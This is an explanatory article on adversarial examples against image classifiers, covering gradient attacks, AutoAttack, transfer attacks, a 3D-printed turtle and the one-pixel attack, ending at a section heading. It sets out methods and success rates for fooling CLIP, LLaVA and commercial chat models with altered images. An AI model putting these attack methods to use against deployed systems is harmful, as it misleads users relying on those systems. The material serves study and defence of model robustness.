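# Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers: Single-Pixel Attacks and Misread Viewpoints

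## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still give the original answer. Most of the research concerns pictures. An image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled photographs to name what a picture shows, can label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Classifiers also fail without an attacker, for instance when a familiar object lies on its side or faces the camera at an odd angle. Researchers often discuss the two weaknesses separately, as Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, and test for them in different ways.

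### From pixels to labels

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. In a colour picture, each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the brightness of red, green and blue, so a 32-by-32 picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures this size. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* explains that the files store each picture as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue. A classifier receives only this list of numbers. Mathematically, the list is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a small change to the picture moves the point a short distance.

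A neural network takes an image's pixel values and computes a score for every possible label. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the right label tends to get the highest score on the training pictures. The softmax function then turns the scores into confidences between 0 and 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", the confidences are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs "cat". Before rounding, the confidences add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the calculation doesn't ensure that a classifier with a confidence of 0.84 is right 84% of the time.

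As a picture changes gradually, its scores change too, and the score for "dog" may eventually equal the score for "cat". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top label changes from one class to another. An attacker looks for a small change that moves a correctly labelled picture across this boundary to the wrong side.

Two datasets recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is far larger and closer to ordinary photography. The version most studies use has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered the photographs from Flickr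 and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm the labels. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. Networks commonly process these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image.

The two main families of network are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, each covering one neighbourhood at a time, and if a pattern moves, the filter's response moves with it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, turns each into a vector, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and then lets every patch exchange information with every other. The design has little built-in knowledge of how pictures are laid out, so the network has to learn it from data. Trained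 on ImageNet alone, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on some 300 million images first, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet and 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples are a problem for classifiers this accurate as well as for weak ones.

### Measuring a change

The difference between the altered image and the original, pixel by pixel, is the perturbation. Researchers measure its size in three ways:

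- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 size is the straight-line length of the change: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- The L0 size is the number of pixels that differ at all.

Suppose an attacker changes two pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, adding 6 to red, subtracting 2 from green and adding 3 to blue in one, and subtracting 24 from red in the other. The L-infinity size of the change is 24, the L2 size is √(36 + 4 + 9 + 576) = √625 = 25, and the L0 size is 2. Most papers first divide pixel values by 255 to scale them from 0 to 1, which makes the L-infinity size 24/255 (about 0.094) and the L2 size 25/255 (about 0.098).

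The choice of measure matters more than one might expect, as a comparison with two other perturbations of the same picture makes clear:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, as above | 24/255 | 0.098 | 2 |
| Every value moved up or down by 8 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 255/255 | 1.73 | 1 |

A faint grain over the whole picture and a single white dot have almost the same L2 size, but the grain has a much larger L0 size and a much smaller L-infinity size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, adopted what have become the usual limits: an L-infinity size of 8/255 or an L2 size of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity size of 4/255 for ImageNet. The two-pixel change above exceeds the CIFAR-10 L-infinity limit but is far below the L2 limit, while the grain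 meets the L-infinity limit but exceeds the L2 limit. The white dot exceeds both, and only an L0 limit, the kind used in the one-pixel attack, would allow it.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the classifier. For images, one of the size limits just given usually defines the allowed changes. The constraints differ for other kinds of data. For example, someone disguising a malicious PDF can easily add objects to the file, but it is hard to remove any without corrupting it.

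A white-box attack uses the network's internals, especially its weights, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. Some attacks fall between these, because an attacker without access to the internals can train a stand-in model on similar data, attack that, and try the result on the real target. Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, which is easier. Older security papers such as *Wild Patterns* (2017) call these "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks.

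Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may apply any perturbation within a stated limit. The gap can be wide even for networks trained to resist attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

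Researchers cannot compute exact robust accuracy for networks of useful size, because ruling out every allowed perturbation of every test image would take too much computation. Instead, they run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. The bound can be loose, as Croce and colleagues found when they re-examined one defence whose inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The standard test lowered the figure to 18.5%, and one of that test's own attacks, restarted 30 times instead of once, lowered it to 7.4%.

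That standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. They run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely accepted, and counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench ranking at the 8/255 limit.

By definition, a person would still give an adversarial example its original label, but researchers usually don't check this. Limits on the size of the change are supposed to guarantee it. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team and the AI model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model. By their criteria, 727 of the images, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed the original object, and some plainly showed something else. Three people from one laboratory are a small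 sample, and the model was unusually resistant to attack, which pushes attacks towards changes that people can also see. Still, the assumption is only approximately true for such small images at a limit of 8/255.

### The discovery

Research on attacking classifiers predates the interest in images. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces this research to work on spam filters from 2004 onwards. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, where the attacker modifies the input to a trained model. The paper distinguishes evasion from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

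Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, described a general way to evade a classifier by following the slope of its score downhill until the label changes. They made a simple linear classifier misread a handwritten "3" as a "7", although the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files, and adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get past the detector's linear version. Attacks built using a stand-in model trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well as attacks built with full knowledge of the target. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in these tests, but this was because their scores were almost flat over large regions, where the basic search stalled.

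In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny perturbations could make the networks then setting records in image recognition mislabel images. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for these altered images, and their search found one for every sample they tried. In one figure, the network labels photographs of quite different things "ostrich" after changes that a reader can barely see, if at all.

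Two of their observations were especially hard to reconcile with what people believed about neural networks. First, accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 0% under the tailored perturbations, which were very small, but stayed at 51% under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hard for people to read. Second, many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so a quirk of one network's weights could not explain the errors.

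Szegedy and colleagues recalled an argument that deep networks can generalise even to images relatively far from any training picture in pixel space, such as the same object seen from another viewpoint. That argument assumed that a network is reliable on images very close to its training pictures. The tiny perturbations were surprising because they fooled networks on these nearby images.

### Attack and distribution shift

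In practice, classifiers often fail on far-away pictures too, which is the other kind of failure. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. The term can cover entirely new kinds of object, but here, as in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), the object belongs to a known class and only its setting or appearance has changed, e.g. a new background, a sketch in place of a photograph, or an unusual pose.

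Adversarial examples and natural shifts differ in how the images are chosen. An attacker searches the small region around one picture for its worst point, and a single misclassified point is enough, even if random sampling would never find it. In a natural shift, the images come from the world without such a search, and the measure is average accuracy over them. A classifier may therefore do well on varied photographs even though a small change to any one of them can produce a wrong label. Conversely, a classifier may be stable everywhere within 8/255 of a picture of an upright chair and fail on the same chair overturned, because many pixel values differ between the two pictures by far more than 8/255.

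Experiments support this in both directions. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from the web. One version scores 69.6% on ImageNet, 77.1% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object, and 50.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an earlier network got them wrong. Under a white-box attack, all three figures drop to 0.0%. In the same tests, retraining a smaller CLIP model on attacked images raised its ImageNet accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 9.7%, but its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-A pictures fell from 31.1% to 4.2%. Part of that fall reflects a general loss of accuracy, since the model's score on unaltered ImageNet pictures also dropped, from 64.4% to 39.5%.

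Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had tried to remove that complication. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and asked whether a model did better on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Resistance to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. The one partial exception was adversarially trained models (models trained on freshly attacked images), which were steadier than predicted from one video frame to the next, by an average of 6.7 percentage points in one test set and 4.9 in another. Even this gain was of doubtful use. Among models of one common design, adversarial training reduced overall accuracy, and so lowered accuracy on the worst frames of the first set by an average of 8.5 points.

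The two abilities are somewhat related, however. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on blurred or noisy pictures and on test sets from other sources. These models often had higher clean accuracy too, which may explain much of the link. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the relationship could be positive or negative. If most photographs of water birds in a training set have water behind them, a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. In their simplified model, training on perturbed data can strengthen or weaken this reliance on the background, depending on how imbalanced the training data are and whether the birds or the backgrounds are easier to tell apart.

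## How are label-flipping perturbations found?

Most methods for finding these perturbations keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the picture to raise the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the correct label. Training does the reverse, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.84 gives a loss of about 0.17 and a confidence of 0.04 gives about 3.2.

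Both procedures depend on the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss rises or falls as each adjustable number increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes these slopes for the weights, can also compute them for a picture's 3,072 values. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the picture. If J is the loss, x the picture, η the change to it and g the gradient, then for small changes

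J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε, which is an L-infinity limit. Each term in the sum involves only one value, so the attacker can choose the changes separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. The whole attack is therefore

η = ε · sign(g)

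where sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each value. Only the direction of each slope matters, because the L-infinity size depends on the largest single change and moving the other values just as far adds nothing to it. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and steps the opposite way, to lower it.

A linear classifier with two labels makes the effect easy to calculate. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total is positive or negative. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weights have a mean size of 0.05 and the limit is 8/255, the attack moves the score by

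3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

With the standard formula for two labels, a score of 4.8 means a confidence of about 0.99, so the attack could lower the confidence from about 0.99 to 0.5. Each value contributes less than 0.002 to the shift, but all the contributions are in the same direction. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel, and with weights all of size 0.05 the typical shift would be only about 0.09. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this accumulation as the main reason adversarial examples exist.

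The method is exact for a linear classifier and only approximate for a neural network, but the approximation was good enough to fool the networks of 2014. When each pixel could change by at most a quarter of the full brightness range, one network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A network's loss curves, so the slopes at the original picture become a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

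xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where xₜ is the picture after t steps, gₜ is the gradient at that picture, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a picture outside the limit with the nearest one inside it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
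4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from its original or outside the valid range of brightness.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Without the projection, seven steps in the same direction would move a value by 14, past the limit. Suppose a value is originally 100, so it can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If its slope stays positive, it goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the picture reverse its slope, in which case the next step takes it back to 106. The fast gradient sign method can't make such corrections because it takes only one step. Under an L2 limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation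 to the permitted length if it is too long.

A search that only climbs can get stuck on a local peak, so the random start matters. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test pictures. It ended at many peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Extra steps did make the attack more effective. One of their networks, trained on attacked pictures, correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but only 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

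### The smallest change that works

PGD takes a limit as given and searches for the most damaging change within it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) instead asked how small a change could be and still produce a chosen label. Their L2 attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The term ‖δ‖² is the square of the perturbation's L2 size. The function f is the amount by which the target label's score falls below the highest score among the other labels, or zero if it doesn't fall below. If the scores are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", and the target is "dog", f is 2. Once the score for "dog" equals the score for "cat", f is zero, and only shrinking the perturbation can reduce the total further.

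The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching the target label. If c is too small, the search barely changes the picture and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search reaches the target label but changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to look for the smallest c that still produced the target label, trying a lower value after each success and a higher one after each failure.

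The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this without clipping by writing each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and searching over w. After the search, they rounded each value to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. Their changes were so small that rounding could undo them, and when it did, they repaired the image by changing one value at a time.

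The results are dated, but they show how much better a careful search can work than a single step. On an ImageNet network of the time, with target labels chosen at random, the L-infinity version of the attack always succeeded, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.006, or about 1.5/255. The fast gradient sign method reached the target for 2% of the images at any step size. On CIFAR-10, the L2 version also succeeded every time, with an average perturbation size of 0.33, below today's usual limit of 0.5.

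The function f uses the raw scores instead of the confidences, which lets the new attack work against a defence called defensive distillation. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the scores roughly 100 times larger. The confidence in the top label was then so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the usual loss to exactly zero, so the earlier attacks had no gradient to follow. The defence had not removed the adversarial examples, and the new attack found one for every image they tried.

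### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can't run backpropagation, but may be able to submit pictures and read the network's confidences. One approach is to estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value slightly, measuring how the confidence changes, and repeating this for the other values. Each step takes thousands of queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and over 150,000 for an ImageNet picture at the usual size. In random search, the attacker instead tries a random change and keeps it only if it lowers the confidence in the correct label. The Square Attack, a well-known example, alters randomly placed square patches. The search behind the one-pixel attack also needs only the network's outputs.

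In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an image that fools a stand-in network and then tries it on the target, which requires no earlier queries to the target. Success depends on how much the two networks' errors overlap, which varies widely. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network directly with seven steps of PGD, its accuracy was 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on examples made for a separately trained copy and 86.0%, almost the same as on unaltered images, on examples made for a network of the same design trained in the ordinary way.

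Attackers have two main ways to make transfer more likely. One is to push the picture well past the source network's decision boundary, so that the source gives the wrong label with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that examples of this kind made on an undefended network transferred to a distilled one. The other is to attack several source models at once, which favours changes that exploit their common weaknesses. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), on attacks against AI agents with a price limit, gives rough figures for transfer to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Examples made on either of two open models alone succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% for examples made on both together. Adding further models raised this only to about 45%.

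Much of this transfer seems to happen because many multimodal models process images with a version of CLIP. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder but 39% to 52% on three other encoders.

### AutoAttack: a fixed test

Defensive distillation was one of many defences that looked strong only because the attacks against them were weak. Researchers usually tested their own defences, choosing the attack, its step size and its number of steps themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes of error in PGD: a fixed step size, and a cross-entropy loss whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. They proposed AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune for each new defence. Its four attacks are meant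 to fail in different circumstances:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the limit. At set checkpoints it halves if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and the search resumes from the best picture so far.
- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio** replaces the loss with one that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. AutoAttack runs it against nine target labels.
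- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again with nine target labels.
- **The Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries per picture and uses no gradients.

The basic ratio loss takes the correct label's score minus the highest other score, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. If the correct label scores 4 and the others score 2 and 1, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. If a defence multiplies all the scores by 100, the labels don't change, but the confidence in the correct label rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The ratio loss is still −0.67, so the attack can continue.

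Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic classifiers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. APGD with cross-entropy alone gave 89.48%, but APGD with the ratio loss reduced it to zero. On another classifier, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the Square Attack was the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks, lowering accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

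Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimum test, and it can't reliably judge some defences. The RobustBench ranking excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, classifiers that involve randomness, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every picture they label. Croce and colleagues explain that such designs often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more resistant. Testing them properly takes an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

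### From pixels to objects: the 3D-printed turtle

All these attacks assume that the attacker controls the exact pixel values that reach the network. When a camera captures the image, the angle, lighting and sensor noise change those values, so a perturbation made for one image usually stops working. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) included this variation in the search with a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for a single surface pattern that works on average over many views.

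They applied it to a 3D model of a turtle, with "rifle" as a randomly chosen target label. At each step, the program rendered the turtle in a batch of views, with any rotation and with varying distance, background, lighting and camera noise. It also varied the colours, because 3D printers reproduce them inaccurately. In a simple renderer, each pixel is a weighted sum of points in the surface pattern, so the program could compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pattern. It then adjusted the pattern to raise the average log-confidence in "rifle", with a penalty for visible colour differences from the original.

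Athalye and colleagues printed the turtle and took 100 photographs while moving around it. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled 82 of them "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and labelled two correctly. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster". The attack was less successful on a printed baseball with "espresso" as its target. Inception v3 gave 59 photographs the target label, 31 another wrong label and 10 the right one.

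The photographs were not a random sample of views, so 82% isn't a general success rate. In simulation, the attack averaged a similar 83.4% across 200 combinations of object and target label. The changes must be more visible to work across a wider range of views, and some of the patterns were noticeable. The classifier recognised an unaltered print of the same turtle in every photograph, so the turtle's viewpoint did not cause the errors.

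### Undefended models in 2026

Modern image encoders are far more accurate and versatile than the networks in these early experiments, but without a defence they still fail under the same attacks. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked it on 16 datasets in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open chat model that passes CLIP's output to a language model, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Their stronger attack is an ensemble that runs APGD against several correct answers, then attacks the pictures that withstood this again with more precise arithmetic.

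| Model and task | Attack | Limit | Score before | Score under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, classification | Square (queries only) | 4/255 | 69.8% | 17.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| CLIP, classification | PGD | 1/255 | 69.8% | 1.6% | Nie and colleagues |
| CLIP, classification | AutoAttack | 4/255 | 69.8% | 0.0% | Nie and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions about pictures | APGD | 8/255 | 54.55% | 12.48% | Malik and colleagues |
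| LLaVA-1.5, questions about pictures | APGD ensemble | 8/255 | 54.55% | 0% | Malik and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5, captions (agreement with human captions) | APGD ensemble | 8/255 | 100.34 | 1.09 | Malik and colleagues |

Changing each value by one brightness level was enough to defeat CLIP almost completely. Other groups reported similar results. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), an undefended CLIP model averaged 61.4% accuracy on eight datasets before the attack and scored 0.0% on every one under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 2.69% over 15 datasets and was zero on ImageNet. Attackers can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. Malik and colleagues reported success rates approaching 100% for targeted attacks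 on LLaVA-1.5, using 25 pictures with three target captions each.

The companies behind the leading commercial models keep the weights secret, so attackers depend on transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) describes an attack that steers a model's reading of a picture towards a chosen target. Its average success rate was 77.1% on ten commercial multimodal models. On six of these, it succeeded 47.7% of the time at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255, compared with 34.3%, 60.2% and 69.7% for the best rival method. The 16/255 limit is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the highest rates come from relatively large changes.

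For comparison, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists success rates for black-box attacks in 2023 of 22% on Google's Bard, 26% on Microsoft's Bing, 45% on OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE. The models and attacks were different then, so the figures can't show whether commercial models have become easier or harder to fool.

Transferred pictures can also work through ordinary chat websites. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows responses from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to altered pictures submitted in a browser. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples and don't indicate how often the attack succeeds.

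## Can changing one pixel change the label?

Most of the attacks described so far make a small change to every pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel in each picture, but by as much as they liked. On the standard CIFAR-10 test images, this changed the label of 23% to 35% of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly, depending on the network. The paper's best-known figure, about 68%, comes from a modified set of CIFAR-10 pictures.

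Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already used single-pixel changes as the starting point for an attack that altered about 30 pixels. Su and colleagues say they were the first to measure systematically how often changing just one pixel changes the label.

### The optimisation problem

If x is the picture, e the perturbation and f_adv the network's confidence in the target label, the usual problem for a targeted attack is

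maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖ ≤ L

where L limits the length of the change. Su and colleagues kept the goal and replaced the limit:

maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ d

Here ‖e‖₀ is the L0 size, which counts the pixels changed, and d is the maximum number the attacker may change. The main experiments used d = 1, and others used 3 and 5. The pixel's new colour can be anything the image format allows. For an untargeted attack, the search can instead minimise the confidence in the correct label.

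Su and colleagues describe a one-pixel change as a move along one axis of the input space. This is exact only for greyscale pictures, because a colour pixel has three values. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker picks one of 1,024 pixels and moves within a three-dimensional slice of the 3,072-dimensional space. An attacker with an L-infinity limit can change all 3,072 values at once, but each only by a small amount. The follow-up study *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network can be vulnerable to one attack and not the other because they search such different regions.

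A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours, which gives about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, too many to try. The gradient is also less useful here than in the earlier attacks, because it shows the effect of a slight colour change, while this attacker wants to change a colour drastically and must also choose the pixel. Su and colleagues therefore used a search method that needs only the network's confidences.

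### Differential evolution

Differential evolution, which Storn and Price introduced in 1997, keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by trial and error. In the one-pixel attack, a candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random. Every position is equally likely, and the colours come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
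2. Apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the picture and record the network's confidence in the target label.
3. For each candidate, the "parent", combine three randomly chosen members of the population into a "child".
4. Test the child on the picture, and keep whichever of parent and child gives the higher confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations.

The rule for making a child is

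xᵢ(g + 1) = xᵣ₁(g) + F · (xᵣ₂(g) − xᵣ₃(g))

where g is the generation, r1, r2 and r3 are three different random members of the population, and F is a scale factor, set to 0.5. In words, the search takes one candidate and shifts it by half the difference between two others. An invented example shows one update:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate r1 | 12 | 20 | 180 | 40 | 90 |
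| Candidate r2 | 18 | 10 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
| Candidate r3 | 8 | 14 | 130 | 60 | 70 |
| Half of r2 minus r3 | 5 | −2 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Child | 17 | 18 | 240 | 60 | 70 |

The child turns the pixel at column 17, row 18 bright red. Suppose the picture shows a cat, the target is "dog", and the classifier's confidence in "dog" is 0.22 with the parent's change. If the confidence is 0.31 with the child's change, the child replaces the parent in the population. If it is 0.15, the search discards the child and keeps the parent.

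In the February 2018 version of the paper, Su and colleagues printed a plus sign between the last two terms of the formula, where the standard method has a minus sign. With a plus, the child in the example would have a red value of 370, above the maximum of 255, and the population's average would double every generation. The final version has the minus sign, so the plus was almost certainly a misprint rather than the rule their program followed.

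Basing each step on the difference between candidates lets the search adjust its step size. At first the candidates are scattered and the differences are large, so the children land all over the picture. As the candidates gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search refines position and colour. Because each child can replace only its own parent, one good early candidate can't quickly crowd out the rest. Su and colleagues left out crossover, a common extra step that mixes the child's values with the parent's.

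In plots of successful attacks, confidence in the correct label sometimes fell smoothly and sometimes dropped sharply from one generation to the next. One would expect a sharp drop when a child solution changes a pixel to which the network is unusually sensitive.

### The number of queries

A full run tests about 40,000 altered pictures, or roughly one in every 430,000 possible changes. Most of the successful runs ended sooner. The average was 16,000 queries for the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), 12,400 for Network in Network (NiN) and 20,000 for VGG16, the three convolutional networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The Square Attack has a much lower limit of 5,000 queries, but it may alter many more pixels.

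The search requires the classifier's confidence scores. If a service returned only the top label, nearly all the candidates would look equally good until one changed that label. Su and colleagues therefore call their method a "semi-black-box" attack.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The first and larger experiment used pictures from a CIFAR-10 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Su and colleagues picked 500 pictures at random for each network and ran nine targeted searches on each picture, one for each of the other classes. They counted the untargeted attack as successful if at least one of the nine searches reached its target. They later repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with 300 pictures for targeted attacks and 500 for a direct untargeted attack.

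| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 85.6% | 87.2% | 83.3% |
| Kaggle pictures: untargeted success | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle pictures: targeted success | 19.82% | 23.15% | 16.48% |
| Kaggle pictures: average confidence in the wrong label | 79.40% | 75.02% | 67.67% |
| Original test set: untargeted success | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original test set: targeted success | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
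| Original test set: average confidence in the wrong label (untargeted) | 56.57% | 60.08% | 53.58% |

The targeted rates are much lower because they count every combination of picture and target class. On AllConv, a rate of 19.82% over nine targets means one pixel could move the average Kaggle picture into 1.8 other classes. The same calculation for the original test set gives 0.3 classes per picture. For most of those pictures, all nine searches failed, and the rest could usually be moved into only one or two classes.

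VGG16 was the hardest network to fool on the Kaggle pictures, but AllConv was clearly the hardest on the original ones. With 500 pictures, each of the original untargeted rates has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so the gap between NiN and VGG16 in those rates could be due to chance.

These rates give a rough robust accuracy. If the networks' accuracy stayed close to the table's figures, one-pixel attacks would leave AllConv right on about 66% of the original test pictures and the other two networks on about 57%. These are upper bounds, but they are far above the near-zero accuracy that gradient attacks usually produce on undefended networks. Su and colleagues make a similar comparison with published attacks on NiN, in which changing 33 pixels fooled the network on 97.89% of pictures and the fast gradient sign method, which changes all 1,024 pixels, fooled it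 on 93.67%.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

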